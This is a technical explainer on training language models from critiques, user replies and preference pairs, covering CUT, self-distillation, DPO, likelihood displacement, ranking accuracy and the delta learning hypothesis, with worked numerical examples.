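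$$\pi^*(y \mid x, f) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; p(f \mid x, y)}{\sum_{y'} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y' \mid x)\; p(f \mid x, y')}$$

Suppose the reference model writes summary A with probability 0.6, summary B with 0.3 and a fully correct summary with 0.1, and an annotator would call these "accurate and complete" 1%, 10% and 80% of the time, respectively. Multiplying the two probabilities for each summary gives 0.006, 0.03 and 0.08. Dividing by their sum gives 0.05 for A, 0.26 for B and 0.69 for the correct summary, so putting the praise in the prompt makes the correct summary about seven times as likely.

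Reinforcement learning would reach the same distribution if its reward were $\log p(f \mid x, y)$, where $f$ is the chosen praise, and its KL penalty had a weight of 1. Nobody can compute that reward when $f$ comes from a person. Conditional training needs only samples of what people wrote, and it treats good and bad feedback the same way.

The result holds only for feedback that can occur in the training data. If no training response received the feedback "accurate and complete", the loss doesn't constrain what the model does when those words appear in its prompt. A label such as "Excellent" recurs thousands of times, but a free-form critique may appear only once, so a developer who prompts the model with free-text praise relies on its general grasp of language. The method of Luo and colleagues builds on this. They expect a model that has seen responses with different mixtures of strengths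 and faults to work out what a response with only the strengths would look like. After the first stage of training, they prompt the model with positive feedback to generate new responses, collect critiques of those responses, and train the model again.

### Penalising the words that a critique explains

Contrastive unlikelihood training (CUT), which Xu and colleagues propose, uses conditioning to find out which tokens a critique is about. The model scores the same flawed response twice, under a prompt that asks for a response matching a given judgement. In one case the judgement is the true critique $f^-$, and in the other it is a false positive one, $f^+$. A token that the critique complains about should be more probable when the prompt contains the complaint. CUT flags token $y_t$ if

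$$\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, f^-, y_{<t}) > \lambda\, \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, f^+, y_{<t})$$

where $y_{<t}$ is the response up to that point and Xu and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 1.1 or 1.2. With invented probabilities for two tokens of summary A and $\lambda = 1.2$, the rule works as follows:

| Token | Probability under the true critique | Probability under false praise | 1.2 × the latter | Flagged? |
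|---|---|---|---|---|
| "13" | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.48 | Yes |
| "library" | 0.95 | 0.94 | 1.13 | No |

CUT treats the two tokens differently in its loss. An unflagged token keeps its usual SFT term, $-\log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$. For a flagged token, an unlikelihood term takes its place:

$$-\alpha\, \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, f^-, y_{<t})^{\gamma}\, \log\big(1 - \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\big)$$

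The factor before the logarithm makes the penalty larger for tokens that fit the critique well, and $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ control its strength. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\gamma = 1$, the factor for "13" is 0.35. Given only the notice, the model assigns "13" a probability of 0.6, so the penalty is $0.35 \times 0.92 \approx 0.32$. Lowering that probability to 0.2 would reduce the penalty to 0.08. A second part of the loss trains the model to condition on critiques, using flawed responses with their critiques in the prompt and satisfactory responses without critiques.

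The penalty identifies the model's error but not the correct replacement. The critique of summary A gives the right date, but it appears only as context, so "3" never becomes a target. When "13" loses probability, the other tokens gain, and "3" gains most only because the model already ranked it second. If "30" had ranked second, CUT would have raised its probability most instead.

The threshold also lets some errors through. A probability cannot exceed 1, so with $\lambda = 1.2$ the rule can never flag a token whose probability under false praise is above 0.83. A model that is confident of a wrong date may therefore keep it. Omissions are also hard to handle. If the complaint is that summary B leaves out the reopening, the summary contains no wrong word to penalise.

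Still, it is essential to choose which tokens to penalise. When Xu and colleagues penalised every token of the flawed responses, training did not converge. Liu and colleagues found that adding an unlikelihood loss on whole negative responses made SFT worse. Most of the words in summary A are correct, and penalising every token pushes the model away from those words too.

### Why imitating flawed responses does damage

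Xu and colleagues compared five ways of using the same 1,317 critiques from an existing collection called Shepherd. They trained two 13-billion-parameter models, the plain Llama 2 and the already aligned Llama-2-chat. The scores below are from AlpacaEval and show how often GPT-4 preferred the model's response to one from DaVinci003.

| Training method | Llama-2-13b | Llama-2-chat-13b |
|---|---|---|
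| None | 1.87 | 81.09 |
| Critique prediction | 7.11 | 33.21 |
| Conditioning on the critique (hindsight) | 10.22 | 36.67 |
| SFT on revisions | 4.01 | 79.31 |
| DPO on revisions against originals | 3.11 | 83.22 |
| CUT | 61.06 | 90.73 |

Critique prediction and hindsight more than halved the chat model's score. Both methods train the model to imitate the responses in this training set, none of which counted as satisfactory.

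The harm is greatest for an aligned model because cross-entropy pushes hardest towards targets to which the model gives a low probability. That helps when the target is a revision, but here the target is the flawed summary A. A good model that has learned to avoid the error "13" might give it a probability of only 0.05, so the push towards it is proportional to 0.95, compared with 0.4 for a weaker model that gives it 0.6. The plain Llama 2 gained from the same data, probably because even a flawed answer teaches an unaligned model to answer at all.

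Hindsight should be safer, since its flawed responses always follow a critique that explains the flaws. But the model uses the same parameters whether or not the prompt contains a critique, so what it learns in one setting can carry over to the other. The test also put hindsight at a disadvantage. The data contained no satisfactory responses, so the model never learned what kind of response should follow praise, and the test prompt that Xu and colleagues describe contains no judgement. The result is evidence against conditional training on flawed responses alone, and weaker evidence against a version that includes good ones.

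The two methods that use revisions did little harm to the chat model but barely helped the plain one. Xu and colleagues suggest this is because the model being trained also wrote the revisions, and an unaligned model revises badly.

CUT also imitates most of each flawed response, but it penalises the flagged tokens, which seems to protect the model. When Xu and colleagues removed the part of the loss that contains the penalty, the chat model's accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, dropped from 52.58% to 39.01%. Without that part and without satisfactory responses, CUT reduces to hindsight, which also scored 39.01%.

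These results are from older models, and the benchmark leaves a strong model little room to improve. CUT raised Mistral 7B from 69.33 to 82.75 but Llama 3 8B only from 93.79 to 94.09. Xu and colleagues also ran CUT on the chat model's own responses, with GPT-4 writing new critiques in each round. The score reached 89.75 after one round and 91.68 after four, then fell to 90.68. They describe the first round as better than training on the existing critiques, but they report a slightly higher score for that training, 90.73, though it used more critiques. The experiment therefore doesn't show that critiques of a model's own responses work better.

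In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) report similar damage to a newer model. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on the assistant's responses in logged conversations. Some of these responses came from GPT-3.5 Turbo, and users expressed dissatisfaction in more than half of the conversations. The model's score on AlpacaEval 2.0, a later version of the benchmark, fell from 37.9 to 18.9. When they instead trained the same model on the same conversations with a method that used the users' replies, the score rose to 46.1.

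### The model as its own teacher

A model can learn from the critique itself through self-distillation. Distillation usually means training a small model, the student, to match the probabilities of a larger one, the teacher. In self-distillation, the two are the same model with different prompts. The student sees only the original prompt, while the teacher also sees feedback on the student's response. If the model can use the feedback, the teacher's probabilities will be better than the student's, and training moves the student towards them.

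Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, call their algorithm SDPO, for self-distillation policy optimization. The student writes a response $y$ and receives feedback $f$. The teacher doesn't write a new response, but assigns probabilities at each position of the existing one. The loss adds up the divergence between the two:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\big\|\, \bar{\pi}_\theta(\cdot \mid x, f, y_{<t})\big)$$

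The bar means that the update treats the teacher's probabilities as constants. Without this, training could reduce the loss by making the teacher ignore the feedback. The resulting signal for any token $v$ at position $t$ is a log-ratio:

$$A_t(v) = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(v \mid x, f, y_{<t})}{\pi_\theta(v \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

Training makes a token more likely when this is positive and less likely when it is negative. For the date in summary A, the probabilities might be:

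| Next token | Without the critique | With the critique | Signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| "13" | 0.60 | 0.05 | −2.48 |
| "3" | 0.30 | 0.90 | +1.10 |
| Anything else | 0.10 | 0.05 | −0.69 |

CUT also compares probabilities under two prompts, but it uses the critique in the opposite way. It prompts the model for a response that deserves the critique, which makes "13" more likely. Self-distillation prompts the model for a response that takes the feedback into account, which makes "13" less likely and "3" more likely. The student can therefore learn the right date from the critique without a written revision. Hübotter and colleagues compute the signal for the 100 most probable tokens at each position. Kleine Buening and colleagues estimate it from one token per position, which takes less compute.

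Hübotter and colleagues tested this on 131 contest programming problems from LiveCodeBench, with error messages and failed tests as the feedback. Qwen3-8B solved 27.9% of the problems before training, 41.2% after GRPO and 48.8% after SDPO. The error messages account for only part of SDPO's gain, because when the model had solved a problem in another attempt, the teacher's prompt could also include that solution. In a separate test after 60 training steps, the student reached 39.9% with error messages alone, 42.6% with its own solutions alone and 48.3% with both.

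The method depends on a model that can interpret feedback. SDPO's advantage over GRPO shrank in smaller Qwen3 models, and SDPO did worse than GRPO with the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. The teacher also needs to change slowly. When its parameters followed the student's at every step, training eventually diverged, and accuracy peaked at 36.1%. Accuracy reached 48.8% with a teacher that kept the original parameters, and 49.3% and 50.6% with versions that changed gradually.

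### Learning from what users say next

Kleine Buening and colleagues use the user's next message as the feedback. If a user reads summary A and replies "It says 3 March, not 13", only the teacher, not the student, sees that reply. They trained on about 14,000 conversations, containing about 50,000 replies, from WildFeedback, a collection filtered for signs of dissatisfaction and requests for changes.

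Qwen3-8B improved slightly on all five main measures. Its AlpacaEval 2.0 score rose from 49.3 to 51.9, and its accuracy on IFEval, which tests whether a model obeys precise instructions, rose from 83.9% to 85.0%. Two 7-billion-parameter Olmo3 models mostly gained a point or two at best. Qwen3-4B had the largest single gain, 8.2 points on AlpacaEval 2.0, but its score on difficult mathematics and coding prompts fell from 9.0 to 7.8.

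Many replies contain no feedback. For example, a user who asked for an email to a colleague may next ask what 27 times 4 is. Kleine Buening and colleagues found that the signal in such examples was close to zero at nearly every token, because the unrelated question hardly changed the teacher's probabilities. In the library example, an unrelated question might move the probability of "13" from 0.60 to 0.59, giving a signal of −0.02 instead of −2.48. The method therefore needs no separate filter to decide which replies count as feedback.

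However, the signal from a change of subject isn't perfectly neutral. It was occasionally slightly positive for tokens the model had been unsure of, so a user who gives up on a bad answer and moves on could reinforce it a little. In a larger test, the researchers trained Qwen3-8B on a random sample of conversations without the filter. Its AlpacaEval 2.0 score still rose, from 49.3 to 50.7, but its score on difficult mathematics and coding prompts fell from 14.0 to 13.4. Uninformative replies seem mostly to weaken the benefit.

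They also tested adaptation to a single user. Qwen3-4B wrote summaries for a simulated reader who liked concise, casual ones. After 50 interactions, a judge model preferred its summaries to the original model's more than 85% of the time. Qwen3-8B served as both the reader and the judge, so this shows how fast the method can adapt but not whether real people would notice the difference.

### Where supervised training ends

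Chain of Hindsight, CUT with existing critiques, and the first stage of the feedback-conditional policy all train on fixed texts and labels, so they are supervised in the sense used so far. Self-distillation on logged conversations is a borderline case. The conversations are fixed and the model generates no new responses, but it computes the targets during training, so they shift as the model changes.

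In SDPO's original form, the current model writes new responses at every step, and these need feedback. A program can provide it automatically by returning an error message, but a person can't keep up with thousands of new responses, so for general text another model usually has to write the critiques. *MulFeRL* (2026), which describes a reinforcement-learning method with verbal feedback, uses SDPO as a baseline and lists GPT-4o as the feedback provider.

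A comparison of SDPO with SFT by Hübotter and colleagues shows the benefit of this extra generation. For SFT, they had the teacher write its own solutions and fine-tuned the student on the successful ones, which is close to ILF. The student solved 42.7% of the programming problems, compared with 48.8% with SDPO, and lost slightly more of its ability on other tasks. SFT also needed twice as many generated responses for the same number of steps. The methods differ both in whether the teacher or the student wrote the training text and in how the loss uses it, so the result can't separate the benefit of training on the student's own responses from that of token-by-token correction.

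Song and colleagues' own self-distillation method combines revisions with rewards. After a critique, the model writes a second response $y_1$, and training changes the probability of $y_1$ as an answer to the original prompt. The weight on each example is the reward for $y_1$ minus the average reward of the first attempts. Suppose one of four first-attempt summaries is correct and all four revisions are correct. Each revision then has a weight of $1 - 0.25 = 0.75$. Subtracting the average reward of the revisions instead would give each revision a weight of zero, and the model would learn nothing from a critique that had worked every time. A failed revision has a negative weight, so the model learns to avoid it, whereas ILF would either discard it or imitate it.

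This method solved 80.2% of the Knights and Knaves puzzles. It did worse when Song and colleagues replaced each critique with a sentence saying only whether the answer was correct, so the content of the critiques mattered. They also tried correcting for the revisions having come from a model that had seen a critique. The correction made training unstable, because small differences in probability multiply over a long response, and the method performed better without it. Scheurer and colleagues dropped the same kind of correction from ILF when they assumed that every revision was equally probable.

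## How does a model learn from ranked answers?

Comparing summaries A and B produces a single preference, which the training loss has to turn into a change in the probability of every token in both summaries. DPO does this with a statistical model of how people choose.

### Scores behind the choices

The Bradley–Terry model assumes that every response has a hidden score, and that the chance of an annotator preferring one response to another depends only on the difference between their scores:

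$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

Here $y_w$ is the preferred response and $y_l$ the other one. If summary B scores 2 and summary A scores 1, the model predicts that annotators prefer B 73% of the time. Scores of 12 and 11 give the same prediction, so comparisons can't determine the overall level of the scores. The model also rules out cycles, in which most people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

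In RLHF, developers fit the reward model so that its scores make the annotators' choices as probable as possible under this formula. DPO uses the same formula without a separate reward model.

### Deriving DPO

The derivation starts from the objective that RLHF maximises:

$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

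Writing out the divergence and collecting terms turns this into $-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi^*) + \beta \log Z(x)$, where

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y'} e^{r(x,y')/\beta}\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y' \mid x)$$

Only the divergence depends on $\theta$, and it reaches its minimum of zero when $\pi_\theta = \pi^*$. The ideal model is therefore the reference model with each response's probability multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescaled so the probabilities sum to one.

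Suppose the reference model writes summary A with probability 0.6, B with 0.3, and a fully correct summary C with 0.1. Their rewards are 0, 1 and 2. At $\beta = 1$, the ideal probabilities are 0.28, 0.38 and 0.34. At $\beta = 0.1$, the penalty is so weak that C's ideal probability is more than 0.999.

Rafailov and colleagues then solve the same equation for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

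Computing $Z(x)$ would require a sum over every possible response. But it is the same for any two responses to one prompt, and the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between their rewards, so $Z(x)$ cancels. The probability that an annotator prefers $y_w$ now depends only on the language model and its reference. Replacing $\pi^*$ with the model in training and maximising the probability of the recorded choices gives the DPO loss for one pair:

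$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\log \sigma\big(\beta(u_w - u_l)\big), \qquad u = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

The log-ratio $u$ measures how much more probable a response has become since training began, and $\beta u$ replaces the reward model's score. Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, this substitution loses no generality, because every reward function that fits the Bradley–Terry model has an equivalent of this form that differs from it by an amount that depends only on the prompt.

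### What one training step does

A step of gradient descent on this loss moves the parameters in the direction

$$\beta\, \sigma\big(\beta(u_l - u_w)\big)\, \big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big]$$

The first term in the brackets is the SFT update on the preferred response, and the second is the same update on the other response with its sign reversed. The factor in front makes the step larger the worse the model currently orders the pair. It starts at $0.5\beta$ because both log-ratios are initially zero. It falls to $0.27\beta$ when $\beta(u_w - u_l)$ reaches $1$ and rises to $0.73\beta$ when $\beta(u_w - u_l)$ reaches $-1$. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weighting could cause the model to degenerate.

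The two terms cancel over any opening the responses share. Summaries A and B both begin "The library closes for repairs on", so the training signal starts at the first difference, "3" versus "13". DPO can therefore penalize the wrong date without a critique, but it also pushes down the probability of every later token in A, even the correct ones.

### Margins, rankings and negative tokens

Four other supervised losses differ from DPO mainly in what they compare. In their original forms, none of them measures change against a reference model.

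SLiC, in the version for human feedback, requires the preferred response to lead by a fixed margin $\delta$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SLiC}} = \max\big(0,\; \delta - \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) + \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big)$$

In SLiC, a pair has no effect on training once the preferred answer's lead reaches $\delta$, whereas in DPO it continues to have an effect that shrinks as the lead grows. SLiC also adds a cross-entropy term on a target response to keep the model's writing stable.

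RRHF compares average log-probabilities per token, because a response's total probability falls as it gets longer. Suppose summary B is ranked above summary A, and A has 12 tokens and a total log-probability of −12, while B has 8 tokens and a total of −10. B has the higher total, but A has the higher average, at −1.0 against −1.25, so RRHF would still raise B's probability.

PRO uses a whole ranking of $n$ responses, treating it as a series of choices: the best of all $n$, then the best of those left, and so on. With $p_k$ as the per-token average for the response in place $k$, the ranking part of its loss is

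$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{PRO}} = -\sum_{k=1}^{n-1} \log \frac{\exp(p_k)}{\sum_{i=k}^{n} \exp(p_i)}$$

With two responses this has the Bradley–Terry form. Like RRHF, PRO adds SFT on the top response.

CRINGE trains on examples of bad text, which need not come in pairs. At each position in a bad response, it samples an alternative from the tokens to which the model assigns high probability, and trains the model to score that alternative higher than the original token. At "13", the alternative might be "3", but it might also be "30". The method also does this at tokens that were not wrong, such as "library".

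DPO is still in use: *Olmo 3* (2025) and the *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) both describe models trained with it. Features of the other losses also appear in newer variants of DPO. SimPO, from 2024, drops the reference model, averages over tokens as RRHF does, and requires a margin as SLiC does. *Beyond Pairwise* (Tang and Feng, 2025) extends DPO to rankings with a loss that treats a ranking as the same series of choices as PRO does. Tang and Feng note that developers usually break rankings into pairs or keep only the best and worst responses. They report that training on the fuller ranking gave better results with three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. The reuse of these features doesn't show how many developers still use the four original losses.

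### When the preferred response becomes less likely

The DPO loss depends only on the difference between the two log-ratios, so it can fall while the preferred response becomes rarer. With $\beta = 0.1$:

| | Log-ratio of preferred response | Log-ratio of other response | Loss | Preferred response's probability, relative to the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | 0 | 0.693 | 1 |
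| Preferred response rises | +2 | −8 | 0.313 | 7.4 |
| Both responses fall | −2 | −12 | 0.313 | 0.135 |

The last two outcomes have the same loss. In the third row, the model is about seven times less likely to write the response that annotators preferred, and the lost probability has gone to responses outside the pair. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this likelihood displacement. They consider it harmless if the responses that gain probability are as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic if those responses are much worse.

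A language model computes the scores of all words from a shared internal state, so training can't simply raise the preferred word's score and lower the other's. Moving the state changes every word's score at once. As a simplified case, suppose that "Never", "No" and "Yes" lie along one direction at −2, −1 and +1, and that the model starts with probabilities of 0.05, 0.85 and 0.10. Training it to prefer "No" to "Never" moves the state by the difference between those two words, which points towards "Yes". A step of size 1 changes the three scores by −2, −1 and +1, and the probabilities become 0.01, 0.53 and 0.46. "No" is now 46 times as likely as "Never", up from 17 times, but its own probability has fallen while that of "Yes" has risen.

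Razin and colleagues observed this in real models trained on a single prompt with one-word responses. When OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, on average over ten runs, and "Yes" was among the words whose probability rose most. When Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but it mostly went to spellings such as "yes", which is harmless.

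The same effect can undo safety training. Razin and colleagues had Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2B-IT each write two responses to each of a set of unsafe prompts, labelled refusals as preferable, and ran DPO on the pairs. The refusal rate on those training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma. Both models were already fairly safe, so for more than 70% of the prompts both responses were refusals, and preferring one refusal to another resembles preferring "No" to "Never".

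Similar pairs provoke displacement because most of what would raise the preferred response also raises the other one. When DPO pushes them apart, the shared part cancels, and the remaining difference may point towards something unrelated to either. Razin and colleagues measure similarity with the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score:

$$\mathrm{CHES}(y_w, y_l) = \big\langle H_w, H_l \big\rangle - \|H_w\|^2$$

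$H_w$ and $H_l$ are the sums of the model's internal states over all positions in each response. Among models trained on subsets of 512 pairs with different degrees of similarity, a higher CHES score always went with a larger fall in the preferred responses' probability. Edit distance, which counts differences in wording, did not predict the fall. Two refusals that are worded quite differently can therefore be a riskier pair than two summaries that differ by one date.

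Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores raised refusal rates instead of lowering them. Adding an SFT term on the preferred response, as SLiC, RRHF and PRO do in some form, also kept refusal rates from dropping, but raised them less than filtering did. Displacement is often harmless in general instruction training, where DPO has worked well, so it matters most when annotators compare nearly identical responses and the opposite response is dangerous.

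### Whether the model ends up with the right ranking

Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, measured how often a model trained with DPO gives the preferred response (B) a higher probability than the other (A). They call this ranking accuracy. The accuracy that developers usually monitor during DPO compares the log-ratios instead, so a pair counts as correct if B has become more likely relative to A, even if the model still gives A a higher probability.

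Most of the aligned models tested had a ranking accuracy below 60% on common preference datasets. On validation data from AlpacaFarm, Zephyr 7B DPO ranked 42% of pairs correctly by total probability and 54% when probabilities were averaged per token. The first figure is lower because annotators often prefer longer responses, which have lower total probabilities. Three other models, including Llama 2 7B Chat, which was trained with RLHF, had about the same accuracy.

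The objective itself allows much better results. If a share $\alpha$ of annotators prefers $y_w$, perfect optimisation would give

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_w \mid x)}{\pi^*(y_l \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} \left(\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

With $\beta = 0.1$ and only 60% of annotators preferring summary B, the last factor is $1.5^{10} \approx 58$. This is easily enough to reverse the ranking of a reference model that makes A twice as likely as B. For Zephyr, the corresponding ideal accuracy was about 99%, depending on $\beta$.

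In practice, training stops far short of that optimum. Chen, Malladi and colleagues ran DPO on GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B, with three random seeds each, and tracked 1,000 training pairs. In the Pythia run they describe in detail, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the initially misranked pairs by the time the validation loss was lowest. Most of the drop in loss came from widening the margin on pairs the model already ranked correctly.

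They explain this with a threshold. If the reference model gives the wrong response a log-probability that is higher by $c$, the ranking flips only when the loss on that pair falls to $-\log \sigma(\beta c)$. If the wrong response is twice as probable as the right one, $c = 0.69$, and with $\beta = 0.1$ the loss has to fall only from 0.693 to 0.659. But the log-probabilities of long responses can easily differ by 20, which requires the loss to fall to 0.127. The loss of 0.313 in the table above would leave such a pair in the wrong order.

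These were small or older models, and low ranking accuracy does not mean DPO failed to improve their responses. In the Pythia run, ranking accuracy and win rate rose together at first. As the model moved further from the reference model, its ranking accuracy on the recorded responses kept rising, while the win rate of its own responses fell.

### How the choice of responses changes the lesson

A dataset of comparisons also reflects which responses someone chose to compare. If preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly and training is perfect, this need not affect the result. Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, study what happens otherwise. They mainly analyse identity preference optimization (IPO), a relative of DPO that trains the difference in log-ratios towards a fixed target. Its solution has the same shape as the one behind DPO, but with a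 response's average chance of winning in place of its reward:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{1}{\beta} \sum_{y'} \mu(y')\, P(y \succ y')\right)$$

Here $\mu(y')$ is the share of the sampled responses that are $y'$. Suppose readers prefer the complete summary C to A and to B only 55% of the time, because some of them dislike its length, and prefer B to A 95% of the time. If 80% of the samples are A and 10% each are B and C, B wins 86% of its comparisons on average and C wins 55%, so training favours B. If the preferences stay the same but 90% of the samples are B and 5% each are A and C, C wins 55% and B wins 52%, so training favours C. Chen, He and colleagues prove that no fixed way of sampling ranks the response that beats all others first for every set of preferences, though a suitable one exists for each set.

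They also analyse training in rounds, with the model's own responses as the new samples. When preferences follow a consistent order, sampling more of the better responses widens the gaps between them, so the model concentrates on fewer responses. Large updates on mostly self-generated data can then make it collapse onto a single response, while cyclic preferences can make it oscillate. They prove similar results for DPO.

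Another common practice is best-of-$N$ construction, in which a developer samples $N$ responses, picks the best, and pairs it with a random or the worst of the rest. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, analyse what a reward model learns from such pairs. They did not study DPO itself, though it fits the same Bradley–Terry formula. In the simplest case, where the rejected response is a separate random sample, the learned score is

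$$r(x,y) = \log \frac{P_{\text{best of } N}(y \mid x)}{P_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)} + \text{constant}$$

Suppose the starting probabilities of A, B and C are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. With $N = 2$, C is the best of the samples 19% of the time, and its learned score is 1.15 above A's and 0.24 above B's. With $N = 8$, C is the best 57% of the time, and the gaps grow to 5.3 and 1.4. The order stays correct, but the annotators didn't say how much better C was, so the size of each gap comes from $N$ and the sampling probabilities.

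Larger gaps make each comparison more informative, but a large $N$ also concentrates the chosen responses at the top of the quality range, so the data contain few comparisons between middling responses. Pukdee and colleagues therefore recommend a large $N$ when preference labels are scarce and a smaller $N$ when generating responses is the main constraint.

### Learning from two weak responses

DPO trains on the difference between two responses, so it can improve a model even when both are worse than what the model already writes. Suppose a model usually mentions the reopening but sometimes gets dates wrong. Fine-tuning it on summary B, "The library closes for repairs on 3 March", teaches it to leave out the reopening. DPO could instead train it to prefer B to summary D, "The library closes for repairs on 13 March". Both summaries omit the reopening, so the push towards that omission and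 the push away from it roughly cancel, and the model mainly learns to give the correct date.

Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*. They filtered a preference dataset so that every response came from a model weaker than the Llama 3 models they were training. In another test, they trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to prefer its own responses to those of a 3-billion-parameter model from the same family. The results are averages over eight benchmarks.

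| Model and data | Before training | SFT on the preferred responses | DPO on the pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, weak pairs | 57.8 | 54.0 | 59.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, weak pairs | 63.9 | 56.1 | 64.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, own responses over the sibling's | 63.9 | 62.7 | 64.3 |

The gains from DPO were small, but SFT on the same preferred responses lowered the score every time. Reversing the pairs in the last test also lowered it, to 63.2, so it mattered which response was marked as preferred.

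In a larger experiment, Geng and colleagues started with Tülu-3-8B-SFT, which averaged 57.2 over 11 benchmarks. They paired responses from a 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model, which scored 57.5, with responses from a 1.5-billion-parameter one, and always labelled the larger model's response as better. DPO on these pairs raised the Tülu model's score to 63.4. The original Tülu 3 preference data, with responses from much stronger models and labels from GPT-4o, raised it to 63.0. Even pairs from the 1.5- and 0.5-billion-parameter models raised it to 59.3, although the better of those two scored only 45.8.

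SFT, by contrast, improved Tülu-3-8B-SFT only when the responses came from a stronger model, and improved it more the stronger that model was. This follows from the loss, which is lowest when the model reproduces its targets, including their faults. ILF selects the best of several revisions for the same reason, since a revision is worth imitating only if it is better than the model's usual response. However, Tülu-3-8B-SFT had already been fine-tuned on good responses, so it may have had less left to learn from further SFT.

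To explain why a weak pair can help, Geng and colleagues analyse a simple classifier whose quality is the cosine between its parameters and the ideal ones. Suppose the student scores 0.8 and two teachers score 0.3 and 0.1. Imitating either teacher would pull the student down. But the difference between the teachers still points towards the ideal, with a strength of $0.3 - 0.1 = 0.2$. The student improves if

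$$(\alpha_c - \alpha_r)(1 - \alpha_0^2) > \text{noise}$$

where $\alpha_c$, $\alpha_r$ and $\alpha_0$ are the cosines of the better teacher, the worse teacher and the student, and the noise measures how far the difference between the teachers reinforces the student's own errors. The left side is 0.072 here, and would be 0.020 for a student at 0.95. With many parameters, the teachers' errors seldom line up with the student's, so the noise is usually small. The theorem concerns this classifier, not language models.

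Pairs need a clear difference in quality. Geng and colleagues found that performance rose with the average gap up to about 0.55 points on a five-point scale, then levelled off. Training Tülu on pairs of responses from a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model and its 32- or 14-billion-parameter version made it worse, and the probabilities of both responses fell. They suspect that this displacement does more harm when both responses are much better than the model's own, because DPO is then making good behaviour less likely.

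Developers have since applied the idea to models that write out their reasoning. *Olmo 3* reports that further SFT on reasoning from Qwen3 32B hurt the model, but the same texts were still useful for DPO when paired with worse ones. Instella-MoE, trained with DPO on pairs from Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-0.6B, at first scored below its SFT checkpoint. Its developers got DPO to work after switching off two mechanisms that balance the load between the model's specialised parts.

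It is less clear what the model learns from such pairs. Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing the Delta*, trained Nemotron-8B on pairs of mathematical solutions with every combination of right and wrong final answers. Accuracy rose from about 71.1% to between 71.9% and 73.0%, and even training the model to prefer wrong solutions to right ones helped a little. They conclude that the quality of the reasoning matters more than the final answer. Part of the gain may also have come from further training on mathematical text, whichever response was preferred.

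Two models can differ consistently in their habits as well as their abilities. Geng and colleagues showed that DPO can strongly amplify a habit. They started with a model that averaged 5.9 bold section headings per response. SFT on responses with three headings reduced the average to 4.4, but DPO that preferred three headings to two raised it to 81.1, and nearly every word became a heading. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that a tendency to agree with the user can also spread through pairs unrelated to agreement.

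Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, show how easily such a habit becomes a shortcut. If the stronger model uses a stylistic feature in a share $p_c$ of its responses and the weaker one in a share $p_r$, that feature alone identifies the preferred response with accuracy

$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,|p_c - p_r|$$

If the preferred responses all come from a model that uses bullet points 80% of the time, and the rejected ones from a model that uses them 30% of the time, then choosing the response with bullet points, and guessing when both or neither have them, picks the preferred response 75% of the time. More data from the same two models doesn't weaken this shortcut.

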